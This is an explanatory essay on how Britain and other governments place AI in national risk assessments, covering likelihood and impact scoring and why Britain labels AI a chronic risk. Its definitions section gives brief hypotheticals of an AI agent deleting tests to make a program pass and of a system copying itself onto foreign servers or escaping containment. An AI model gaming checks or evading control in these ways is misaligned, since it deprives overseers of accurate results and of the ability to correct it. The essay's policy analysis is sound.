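# How governments classify advanced AI in national risk assessments and resilience plans

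## What national risk assessments are, and the two AI questions they face

In a national risk assessment, a government compares the most serious risks to the country, such as pandemics, floods, power failures and terrorist attacks. Officials and outside experts agree on a list and describe what each event might look like. In many countries they also score each event for likelihood and harm, so that ministers can judge whether a flood or a cyber attack, for example, deserves more attention. The full assessment is often secret, but some governments publish a version of it, such as Britain's National Risk Register.

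A resilience plan, by contrast, is a government's programme for preventing, withstanding and recovering from national emergencies. The UK government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) uses "resilience" for everything from anticipating a disruptive event to recovering from it. It counts deliberate attacks and geopolitical instability as disruptive events, as well as disease and natural hazards.

Artificial intelligence fits poorly in both kinds of document because officials designed them mostly around events with a beginning and an end, such as floods. AI raises two very different problems. One is a possible future system of human-level ability that escapes human control, and the other is the ordinary AI that people and firms already use. A government can take one of these problems seriously while ignoring the other.

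### Who writes them and who reads them

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment is classified. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), hundreds of experts contribute to it from ministries, the intelligence agencies, the devolved governments and outside government. Its readers are officials and local resilience forums, which are regional partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers.

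The UK government's public register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July for a wider readership of people who plan for emergencies as part of their work, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. Households have a separate advice website. The new edition has 95 entries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and omits some highly sensitive subjects.

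The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, which is partly outside government, produces the Dutch national risk assessment. Its seven core organisations include a public health institute, a foreign policy institute and both intelligence services. For the network's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022), experts scored more than 60 scenarios for likelihood and impact. They met in January and February 2022, mostly online because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

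Ireland uses the same name for a looser kind of document. The Irish government's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists 24 strategic risks, including housing, migration and the future direction of the European Union. Ministries and agencies drew it up with a public consultation. The government intends it as a basis for political and public discussion, and departments then do their own, more detailed preparedness work. An entry in the Irish document is therefore a weaker commitment than an entry in the British one, where each risk comes with a scenario and a ministry that has to plan for it.

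### From a list to a budget

On paper, these documents are the first part of a process in which a government identifies a risk, assesses it, assigns responsibility for it, makes a plan and funds the plan.

Flooding in England shows the chain working more or less as intended. The register has separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding. For river flooding, planners assume an event that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and leaves people without electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The Environment Agency, which assesses flood risk in England, estimates that 6.3 million properties are in areas at risk. The UK government has promised £4.2 billion for the first three years of a ten-year flood and coastal defence programme that starts in April 2026.

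That river scenario is a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of a risk, with highly unlikely extremes left out. Every later step depends on it. Planners use it to decide how large their stockpiles, shelters and rescue teams should be, so if officials can't agree on a scenario for a risk, work on that risk tends to stall at the first step.

In Britain, a lead government department owns each risk and is responsible for assessment, planning and response. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report on the previous year's plan, describes how this works. The department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject uses a standard method to estimate how likely the risk is and how much damage it would do. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the others, shares the lead for emergencies that could affect the whole of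 society.

In practice, a risk needs an owner before it can be assessed, because the owner does the scoring. Owners know the subject, but they also have an incentive to score low, since they would have to explain a high score if they had no plan for the risk. Panels of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair, review the results, which provides some protection against this. A risk that cuts across many ministries may have no natural owner, and AI affects health, defence, policing, finance and most other areas of government.

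Departments then prepare for particular risks, for example with flood defences. The government also takes what it calls an all-hazards approach, preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, whatever the cause. In its 2026 check on national preparedness, the Cabinet Office reviewed 23 of these general response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team was assigned to challenge the findings.

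Under the all-hazards approach, a government that leaves AI off its list of risks may still be partly prepared for an AI disaster. The UK government tries to pick a range of risks representative enough that preparing for them will also help with emergencies nobody foresaw, and it doesn't claim that its list is complete. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or software cut the supply. I think this is a good defence of leaving AI off the list when it comes to the aftermath of an AI disaster, but a poor one for the disaster itself, because generators keep patients alive without stopping a system that is still causing outages.

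A government can be underprepared even for a risk it ranks highly. Britain had long ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks when Covid-19 arrived, but the government has since conceded that it was not as prepared as it should have been. The pandemic scenario in its risk registers before 2023 assumed an influenza-like illness. Planners have since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

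A high score does not release any money either. The Dutch analysts say explicitly that their assessment does not decide which threats to put first. Ministers decide that in a separate security strategy, which draws on the assessment. The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the strategy for 2023 to 2029, and the risk assessment beneath it, remain the framework for the whole government. The scores in that framework date from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

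### The two AI questions

Four terms come up constantly in this subject, and officials and commentators don't always keep them apart.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single system that could do the desk work of a tax lawyer, a software engineer and a hospital administrator about as well as the people in those jobs would probably qualify.

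Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent (a system that can take actions on a computer as well as write text) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests. Loss of control occurs when an AI system operates outside human control and regaining control is costly or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers in several countries, where its developer could not reach it.

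Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since the programmer can restore the tests and shut the agent down. Loss of control could also happen without much misalignment, if people let a system run so much of a power grid or a bank that nobody could take the work back.

The question about future AI is what happens if a misaligned system of human-level ability escapes human control and people can't regain it. For a risk assessor, this at least resembles an event, since it might have a date and would certainly call for an emergency response. But while flood planners can consult long records of past floods, nobody has a comparable record for estimating how often a human-level system would escape, or how bad the worst plausible escape would be.

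The risks from present AI are well evidenced, but they don't take the form of a distinct event that starts on a particular day. Criminals misuse AI, which the UK government notes can automate cyber attacks and lower the barrier to entry. Systems fail, as when an agent invents a fact and somebody acts on it. Countries also come to depend on suppliers they don't control. The Dutch analysis *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024) ("Heightened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence") treats reliance on large technology companies and on foreign providers as matters of economic security. Much of the harm also comes through risks that already have their own entries in the assessments, so it is hard to say how much of a given cyber attack is due to AI.

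The two questions are harder to separate than this suggests. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an Australian commentary, reports on a study in which 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats. One was loss of control, meaning that a laboratory loses control of a model because it replicates itself, improves itself repeatedly or gets past its containment. Another was the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A third was "unauthorised AI behaviour", in which an agent pursues goals other than its user's or exceeds its authority. This is misalignment, and because it requires neither human-level ability nor an escape, a government that treats misalignment as a distant risk will miss it.

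### Why officials take the future question seriously

British ministers now face questions about this in Parliament. Asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) replied that the government keeps all its risks under review and already refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. About a week later, the science minister Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) wrote that the government was preparing for the dangers AI might bring and was considering even "very rapid progress" that could transform society and national security. Neither answer commits the government to a forecast.

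The experts in the Australian study estimated a 10 to 20% chance that loss of control would cause at least moderate harm within five years, and a 40 to 50% chance that AI would do such harm by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons. "Moderate" starts at more than nine deaths or $20 million in economic cost, so a fairly contained accident would count. The 10 to 20% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of its future. Nor is it directly comparable with Britain's 5 to 25% for a catastrophic pandemic, because the two thresholds for harm are very different. Even so, governments plan for many events that they consider less than 10% likely.

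### What each government publishes

The UK government leaves chronic risks out of its main scoring and covers them in a companion document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which has 26 entries. The Dutch network updated its assessment in the *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2024) without new scoring. Its in-depth volume lists AI in a section on technologies to watch, alongside quantum technology and photonics. Australia has no national risk assessment, according to The Strategist, so the Australian study used the British method.

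| Government | Public document | Scored? | Label for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Risk Register | Yes | No AI entry among the most significant risks; AI treated as a chronic risk |
| Britain | Chronic Risks Analysis | Separate method | "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Netherlands | National Risk Assessment | Yes | None among the nine threat themes |
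| Netherlands | National Security Trend Analysis | No | "Technology watch and assessment" |
| Ireland | National Risk Assessment | No scores in the published list | "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" |
| Australia | None | Not applicable | None |

None of these labels distinguishes a future system that escapes control from AI already in use. The British wording comes closest because it names "use" and "capability" separately, but both fall under one entry.

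## How risks are scored: likelihood, impact and the worst plausible case

Britain defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-bound event that calls for an emergency response. Officials score each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for the harm it would do. They then plot the two scores on a grid, which lets planners compare a heatwave with a terrorist attack. Most of the judgement goes into deciding exactly what to score, which is difficult for an event with no precedent.

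### Choosing a risk and writing its scenario

A risk qualifies for the UK's public register if it would do substantial damage to the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. In July 2026 the government added seven risks to the register, among them cyber attacks on police systems and interference in the democratic process, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. It removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the country now relies less on them.

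Several of the new entries follow earlier incidents. "Digital resilience failure" builds on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The UK government links its new entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure to reported attacks on that sector. Adding risks after incidents is a sensible way to keep a list current, but it favours risks that have already produced a smaller incident. One exception is "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified yet.

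The department that owns the risk then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, in consultation with experts. This scenario can be milder than the worst event on record. An outbreak of foot and mouth disease in 2001 led to the culling of more than six million animals, but the scenario in the UK government's 2025 register has about 1.9 million. Officials chose a smaller outbreak because controls on disease and on the movement of livestock have improved since 2001. For the pandemic scenario, however, they assumed that no government intervention slows the disease. Both choices are defensible, but they make a large difference to the result. Anyone writing an AI scenario would also have to choose whether to assume that the safeguards at AI companies work.

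The instruction to leave out "highly unlikely" extremes is also unclear. It must mean unlikely versions of an event, such as a pandemic that kills half of the people it infects, rather than unlikely events, because many entries in the register have a likelihood below 0.2%. On the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to turn words into percentages, "highly unlikely" means 5 to 25%, but the government's 2026 guide calls that same band "high". The published method sets no numerical cut-off for leaving out extreme versions, so officials have to use their judgement.

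The likelihood score is the chance of the specific scenario being assessed. For poor air quality, the 2025 scenario is a 30-day episode, and the entry also mentions a 22-day episode that would be less harmful but more likely. Most risks range from mild and frequent versions to terrible and rare ones, and the grid usually shows only one. Officials add a second scenario when it would have very different effects or need very different plans. If a department makes its scenario worse, the impact score tends to rise and the likelihood score tends to fall, so the two scores mean little without the accompanying text.

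### The two scales

The table gives both scales. The likelihood bands and impact labels come from the 2026 guide, and the death and cost figures are example thresholds from the 2025 register. The scales are independent, so a risk can score 1 on one and 5 on the other.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
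| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once during the assessment period. Each band is about five times higher than the one below it. The top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the assessment is relatively unlikely, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. A 5 to 25% chance over five years is equivalent to an average of between once a century and once every 18 years.

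Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into a single percentage.

Officials also use different periods, judging malicious risks over two years and all others over five, on the grounds that malicious threats change much more quickly. The percentages are therefore not quite comparable, although the Cabinet Office treats them as if they were and puts both kinds of risk on the same grid. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. If the danger stayed constant, the chance over five years would be nearly 10%, and an accident with that chance scores 4. So an attack can score one band lower than an accident that is equally likely in any given year.

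For impact, officials score seven dimensions from 0 to 5:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter;
- behaviour, including public outrage;
- essential services, such as transport, energy, food and healthcare;
- the economy;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the borders;
- international relations and international order.

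Each of the seven scores depends on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. Officials then combine them into one overall score. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive that overall score. A risk that severely damages the economy or cuts off essential services can therefore reach the top band without killing many people.

The scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. This probably helps explain why a nuclear miscalculation between other countries scores 4 for impact rather than 5.

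### The pandemic entry in full

The 2026 guide rates a pandemic as 5 to 25% likely and its impact as catastrophic, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. The 2025 register contains the fullest public account of the scenario behind those scores.

Officials start with a respiratory disease, because most of their evidence on pandemics since 1900 comes from respiratory diseases. They assume that the disease spreads unchecked and that, of the people with symptoms, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In this scenario, the emergency lasts at least nine months and may come in several waves.

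The death toll follows from these assumptions. The UK has about 67 million people, and half of that is 33.5 million. Four per cent of this half is 1.34 million hospital patients, the figure in the register, and 2.5% is about 840,000 deaths. The top impact band starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so the scenario's death toll is more than 800 times the threshold. The top band for casualties starts at 2,000, and the hospital cases alone are 670 times that.

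Planners can use numbers like these to compare 1.34 million patients with the number of hospital beds, or to work out how much protective equipment to stockpile. The entry lists what the country would need: disease surveillance, contact tracing, tests that laboratories can scale up, border measures, local plans for handling the dead, and a way to move research money quickly into vaccines. It also covers variations, including a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection.

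The register also has a smaller disease scenario, in which an outbreak begins abroad and reaches Britain before border measures take effect. It assumes up to 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of up to 25%, so at most 500 deaths. It has the same likelihood score as the pandemic and an impact score of 4. The two scenarios are therefore next to each other on the grid, although the pandemic could kill up to 1,680 times as many people.

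### Expert challenge and the final grid

The experts who review each department's scores come from industry, charities, universities and government. They fill gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainty and resolve inconsistencies between scores. For the assessment completed in 2022, the Cabinet Office set up some review groups around types of risk, such as cyber attacks, and others around types of harm, such as damage to essential services. One group looked only at the effects on vulnerable people.

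Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the assessment. In the individual entries, lines extending from the plotted dot show how far the true score might be from the official one. This is important for poorly understood risks because it lets a department publish a rough estimate and show that it is rough.

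The 95 entries in the 2026 register consist of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios appear to be extra versions of a single risk, such as national and regional power cuts, or flooding from the sea, rivers and surface water. The grid has only 73 positions, partly because officials group the most sensitive risks for secrecy and plot the average of each group. The average can hide a very harmful risk that is grouped with several milder ones.

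Scores can also change a lot between editions. The impact score for the loss of drinking water rose from 1, the lowest available, in 2025 to 5 in 2026. The BCI, a professional body for people who plan how organisations keep working in a crisis, notes in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that this is now one of the two most severe risks on the grid, alongside the pandemic. The government says that further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than it had expected; no British water disaster prompted the change.

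The government deserves credit for revising the score, and the current "dynamic" process exists so that officials can update risks whenever they have better evidence. But water supply is one of the most familiar subjects in the register. If its score can go from the bottom of the scale to the top on review, the first score for an entirely new risk deserves very little confidence.

### Disasters larger than the scale

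The top impact band has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 3,000 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 3 million. Neither can score more than 5 overall.

The four lower bands have upper limits of 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each five times the last. If the scale continued this way, band 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, band 6 at 25,000, band 7 at 125,000 and band 8 at 625,000. The pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths, would score 9, and the death of everyone in the UK would score 11. Because the actual scale stops at band 5, all of these death tolls score 5.

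Suppose two accidents each have a 0.1% chance of happening in the next five years, but one would kill 3,000 people and the other 3 million. Multiplying likelihood by harm gives an average of 3 deaths for the first and 3,000 for the second. If both score 5 overall, they appear in the same square of the grid, and a minister who looked only at the grid would have no reason to spend more on the second.

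The bottom likelihood band has a similar problem. It has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. The scores are therefore least informative in the corner of the grid for rare catastrophes. The people who worry most about advanced AI would either put it in or near that corner or argue that it is much more likely.

The cap is reasonable for planning the response to a particular disaster, but it works much less well when officials use the grid to compare risks and decide how to divide money or attention between them. The Cabinet Office stresses that the register is a planning tool for professionals, and a local emergency planner who faces thousands of deaths will need every ambulance and mortuary in the region whether the national total is 10,000 or a million. The text of an entry also gives the full figure, so readers can still tell a pandemic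 from a much smaller disaster.

### Scoring something that has never happened

The British method can score some unprecedented events. No state has ever used a nuclear weapon by mistake, yet the 2026 grid includes a nuclear miscalculation involving neither the UK nor its allies, with a likelihood of 1 to 5%, in the same square as river flooding. Analysts evidently accept that they can roughly estimate the likelihood of an event they have never seen, provided they know who might be involved and what weapons those actors have.

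The escape of a human-level AI system is harder to score because officials would first have to decide whether it counts as malicious. The system wouldn't be a terrorist or a hostile state, but if it were misaligned, it might work against the people trying to shut it down. The method for malicious risks, which assesses intent, capability and vulnerability, fits that possibility quite well. But the developer would presumably not have meant to lose control, which suggests an accident. That decision would determine whether the risk is assessed over two years or five.

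Both periods are short for this purpose. An event that can't happen in the next five years but has a 20% chance of happening in the five after that would score 1 today, the same as something that will almost certainly never happen. Officials update the register often, so the score would rise as the date approached. That would be soon enough for a risk that needs only a few months of preparation, but it might be too late for one that needs new laws, new institutions or international agreements. The government plans further ahead for floods, with a defence programme that runs for ten years.

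The government has already applied this limit to climate tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. When a member of parliament asked whether the government had considered them for the 2025 register, Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, answered that the register focuses on acute risks "likely to occur over the next two-five years". That description is loose, since most entries are unlikely to occur in that time, but it makes the register's time horizon clear enough.

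The rule against highly unlikely extremes is also hard to apply to advanced AI, because informed people disagree about which outcomes are unlikely. A flood planner can leave out the very worst flood because records and models show that it is rare. With AI, some regard a permanent loss of human control as science fiction, while others think it is a likely result of building such systems at all. To write a reasonable worst case, officials would have to take a side in that dispute before scoring anything. If they left out the worst outcomes as implausible, the entry would describe a fairly ordinary technical failure. If they included them, the cap would give the entry the same impact score as a loss of drinking water.

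A department could still score the risk under the existing rules by writing several scenarios of different severity, giving each a wide range and attaching a low confidence rating. But it could not use those rules to show that one scenario is a thousand times worse than another once both are in the top band.

### Criticism and the government's replies

Before Covid-19, people in the field thought highly of the British system. Airmic, a trade body for risk managers, notes in *Building National Resilience* that a 2019 health security index ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. It argues that the pandemic then exposed the system as "inflexible and deficient".

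Critics have repeatedly complained since then that the method treats risks separately, when real emergencies spread from one system to another. In May 2020 academics at Cranfield University argued in a letter to the Financial Times that the UK should do more than classify threats by probability and consequence. *A new approach to UK resilience needed* (2020), a summary of the letter, lists what else they wanted officials to examine: how risks depend on each other, how they cascade, how they affect society and how easily the country could recover.

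In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned engineers from outside government to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The review made 13 recommendations, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* set out the lessons. When it announced the review, the Royal Academy of Engineering (2023) emphasised scenario design and the links between risks, much as the Cranfield academics had done. At the time of the review, the public register looked only two years ahead for every kind of risk, but officials now use five years for non-malicious risks.

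The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) reports that the review's findings fed into changes to that year's assessment and register, although Sheffield has an interest because one of its professors led the review. The Royal Academy of Engineering has since welcomed the government's progress. The government says it has learned from Covid-19 to use several varied scenarios for a risk instead of one, and to consider more kinds of impact and data.

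In *Are we ready?* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee described current resilience plans as largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack. The committee wanted plans for a "polycrisis", in which several emergencies happen together or set each other off. It also thought the government appeared complacent.

Officials count a risk's knock-on effects when they score it. The scenario for a national power outage includes the rapid failure of water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications, which is a large part of why it is catastrophic. The 2026 guide also advises businesses to check how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at once. But the grid gives each risk its own dot and has no position for two separate emergencies in the same week. An AI system that caused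 trouble in several sectors at once would be hard to represent there unless officials wrote a single scenario that covered all of them.

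## Acute and chronic risks: why Britain lists AI as chronic

Britain scores only acute risks for likelihood and impact. Officials classify AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the evolution of germs that survive treatment), and assess it in a separate document without scores. This approach suits most of the harm that AI does today but is much less suited to a sudden emergency, and the government has accepted since 2023 that AI belongs partly in both categories.

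### Where the line runs

An acute risk is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response, while a chronic one is continuous and does its damage over many years. In its 2026 guide, the UK government gives three examples of chronic risks: climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

These definitions distinguish acute from chronic risks by how quickly they take effect and how the government responds. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023*, chronic risks "generally, but not always" take longer to show their effects. Governments tend to deal with them through changes in strategy, operations or policy, whereas an acute risk may need the emergency services and the rest of the civil contingencies system.

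In practice, whether a risk requires an emergency response seems to matter more than how long it lasts. A pandemic requires an emergency response, and the government classifies it as an acute risk even though it expects the extra demand on health and social care to last several years.

The distinction between acute and chronic risks does not depend on severity. According to the 2023 register, antimicrobial resistance kills 7,600 people a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. A single event with the same UK death toll would reach more than seven times the threshold for the top impact band, but antimicrobial resistance has no impact score because officials don't score chronic risks.

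Climate change and heatwaves are the clearest example of a chronic risk and a related acute one. The average surface temperature in the UK has risen by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period, too gradually to cause an emergency on any particular day, and successive governments have responded with legislation and long-term policy. Heatwaves happen on specific dates and can require an immediate response. According to the Cabinet Office, the temperature reached 37.3°C in Suffolk in June 2026 and the authorities issued a red warning for heat. During hot spells the previous summer, COBR, the government's crisis-response unit, activated a network for severe weather. The 2026 register gives heatwaves a likelihood of 1 to 5% and a significant impact, and officials treat climate change as a reason extreme heat has become more likely.

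Antimicrobial resistance is almost as easy to distinguish from an outbreak of disease. The government manages resistance through a five-year plan to reduce the need for antimicrobials, make better use of existing ones and invest in new ones. An outbreak needs a response within days. When meningitis B broke out in Kent, health officials quickly set up sessions to vaccinate people and hand out antibiotics. That response depends on antibiotics that still work, so a chronic risk can weaken a country's defences against an acute one long before anybody notices. The government gives the example of a pandemic in which more patients die of secondary bacterial infections because antibiotics have stopped working.

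AI risks can be partly divided in the same way. Suppose most British banks gradually come to rely on one AI model to approve payments. The growing dependence is a chronic risk, and a regulator could deal with it over several years. If the model then blocks millions of legitimate payments in one afternoon, the country has an acute emergency. The register already has an entry for a technological failure at a major retail bank, so planners would have a starting point, although the plan would be for a failure at a bank rather than a failure of AI.

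The escape of a misaligned system would also be an acute risk by the government's definition, because the response would have to begin within hours, even if the technology had developed slowly.

Many subjects appear as both chronic and acute risks. The table pairs chronic risks from the Chronic Risks Analysis with related acute risks from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*.

| Chronic risk | Related acute entry |
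|---|---|
| Climate change | High temperatures and heatwaves |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease |
| Changes in the nature of terrorism | Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible locations |
| Changes in the nature of cyber security threats | Cyber attacks on infrastructure |
| Animal diseases | Major outbreak of foot and mouth disease |
| Plant pests | Major outbreak of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a plant pest |
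| Impacts from use and capability of AI | None specific to AI |

The chronic label reflects how AI spreads through the economy and society. But officials can call a subject chronic and still list the emergencies it produces, so the label alone can't explain why the register has no AI emergency. Officials might also think, for example, that nobody can write a credible scenario or that the existing entries already cover the consequences.

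### How AI got the label

AI first appeared in the register on 3 August 2023, in the same edition from which the government removed its chronic risks. Tech Monitor (2023) reported this addition, but *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) listed AI among the risks that the government had dropped.

The register's wording made the confusion likely. It has four short texts on chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", one of them about AI. But on an earlier page, officials introduced AI as "another risk being examined by the government", which makes it sound new. Tech Monitor is probably right.

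The government removed chronic risks from its classified assessment in 2022 and later from the public register. Officials wanted to make the register as useful as possible to emergency planners, who deal with discrete events. They also thought that chronic risks needed a separate process, which they were still setting up when they first called AI chronic.

The 2023 text on AI is short and consists largely of plans for a global summit on AI safety, a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and a central government function to monitor AI risks. But officials also wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their examples were a rise in harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Neither is an obvious emergency, so the text lacks a clear example of an acute risk.

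The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the plan for a central function but objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government recognised that AI spanned both categories. Its examples of acute effects were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation, all familiar problems that AI makes worse and none involving a system outside human control. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. Tech Monitor reported that he wanted the prime minister to set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council to track the risk.

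The 2025 register repeated the sentence about chronic and acute risks almost word for word, but reduced the longer text on AI to one line in a table of 26 chronic risks. The UK government had completed an analysis of all 26 by then and had kept it classified, so people outside government could see that AI was listed as chronic but not why.

The government published the analysis on 8 July 2025 and called it the UK's first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. It groups the 26 risks into seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Only 25 have a published assessment, because officials were still reviewing their work on end-to-end encryption.

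The government still classed AI as a chronic risk in July 2026. That month it announced new risk register entries on cyber attacks and digital failures, in which AI may well play a part, but none on AI itself. In a progress report released the same day, the Cabinet Office discusses AI under "longer term challenges". It mentions risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and says that realistic fake images and recordings spread false news faster than ever.

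The classification has barely changed in three years, while the technology has changed a great deal. This may be reasonable, because a category based on how a risk unfolds over time shouldn't change whenever the risk grows or shrinks. Climate change, for example, will still be a chronic risk in 2050, however much worse it gets. But the government said at the outset that AI also posed acute risks, and it has developed that part of its assessment only through AI's effects on other risks.

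### What the AI entry covers

The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis is four pages long. Officials focused on frontier AI, though they note that many of the risks also apply to other AI systems. Their definition includes three lasting problems: progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. They discuss misuse and disruption in some detail but say little more about safety measures falling behind.

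Officials estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which is 8- to 16-fold growth a year. They describe systems that can generate content, pass exams and create images from written instructions. This was a fair description of AI in 2023, and the sources they cite for these capabilities date from 2020 and 2023. The officials do not discuss agents, which can act on a computer with little supervision. This is a serious gap in an analysis of frontier AI, because a system that can take actions has more ways to get out of control than one that only answers questions.

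Most of the harms in the entry are familiar from existing AI. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can corrupt a system by adding harmful material to its training data (data poisoning). Criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse. Officials also discuss privacy, copyright, energy use and global inequality. They expect frontier AI to assist workers more often than it replaces them, but warn that automation could reduce income tax revenue if fewer people have jobs.

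Under "example vulnerabilities", officials list groups that biased systems might harm, repetitive jobs in sectors such as finance and insurance, and a greater danger of cyber attacks as AI makes them easier to carry out. The list does not include dependence on AI, such as a power grid that nobody could run without it.

The analysis lists three examples of mitigation. The AI Security Institute, a government body, is the most relevant to loss of control because it tests advanced systems and advises ministers on the risks. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced by the government in 2024, brings together universities, intelligence agencies and industry to improve cyber resilience. The NHS AI Lab worked on AI in healthcare and has little to do with frontier risks. Officials caution that the mitigations throughout the analysis are examples and may not represent current policy.

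Officials suggest that, in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government, especially among people who have lost their jobs, and that open-source models could help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, they are uncertain how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to reach agreement on AI misuse. An arms race might also lead developers to cut corners on safety, but officials don't explore this.

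A diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including fraud, organised crime and disinformation. A cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are the two acute risks. In both, a person uses AI to do harm. The diagram includes no emergency caused by an AI system pursuing its own goals.

A neighbouring entry on global technology companies reports that two companies controlled 70 to 90% of the UK cloud computing market in 2023. Officials argue that the dominance of global technology companies gives them more money to develop AI models and so concentrates AI risk. The entry helps explain what dependence would mean if a major supplier failed or withdrew its services, but the supplier is still a company that ministers can negotiate with.

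The published Chronic Risks Analysis has no loss-of-control scenario, yet ministers have cited it when answering questions about loss of control. In a February 2026 answer, Jarvis pointed to the analysis and to AI's classification as a chronic risk, and added that the science ministry's separate AI risk register does include loss-of-control scenarios. A few days later, Narayan wrote that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI.

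The entry never suggests that an AI system might itself need containing. This does not mean that the officials who wrote it had dismissed the idea, since they had only four pages for all of frontier AI and their lists consist of examples. But emergency planners outside central government work largely from what the government gives them, and a planner who read the whole entry would learn to expect more effective fraud, more disinformation and more cyber attacks.

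### Foresight in place of probabilities

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science designed a new method for assessing chronic risks. They argue that the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes traditional assessments of probability and impact less effective.

The register rates how likely an event is to happen at least once in the next five years. For climate change, for example, the likelihood is 100%, because it is already happening. Officials could say the same of most other chronic risks. Impact scores have a similar weakness, because the total depends on how many years are counted. At the current rate, antimicrobial resistance would kill 7,600 people in Britain in one year and 38,000 in five.

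This is a good reason not to score the spread of AI through the economy, but a poor one for not scoring the escape of a human-level system, which may never happen. A probability for that event would be useful to ministers, if anyone could estimate it. The obstacle is a lack of evidence, which is not the reason the government gives for avoiding probabilities.

Each assessment in the Chronic Risks Analysis has three parts. Officials first gather published evidence on the current state of the risk and ask experts in government and universities to challenge it. They then look ahead, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops to generate ideas. Finally, in impact mapping, they identify the chronic and acute risks most likely to affect each other. Diagrams of these connections appear at the end of each entry.

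The analysis also shows organisations how to run a similar exercise. Participants begin by choosing several chronic risks, perhaps at random, so that they notice connections they would otherwise miss. The worked example combines AI with cyber threats and skills shortages. In this scenario, criminals use AI to design ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attacks become more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but there aren't enough qualified people, so many firms remain exposed.

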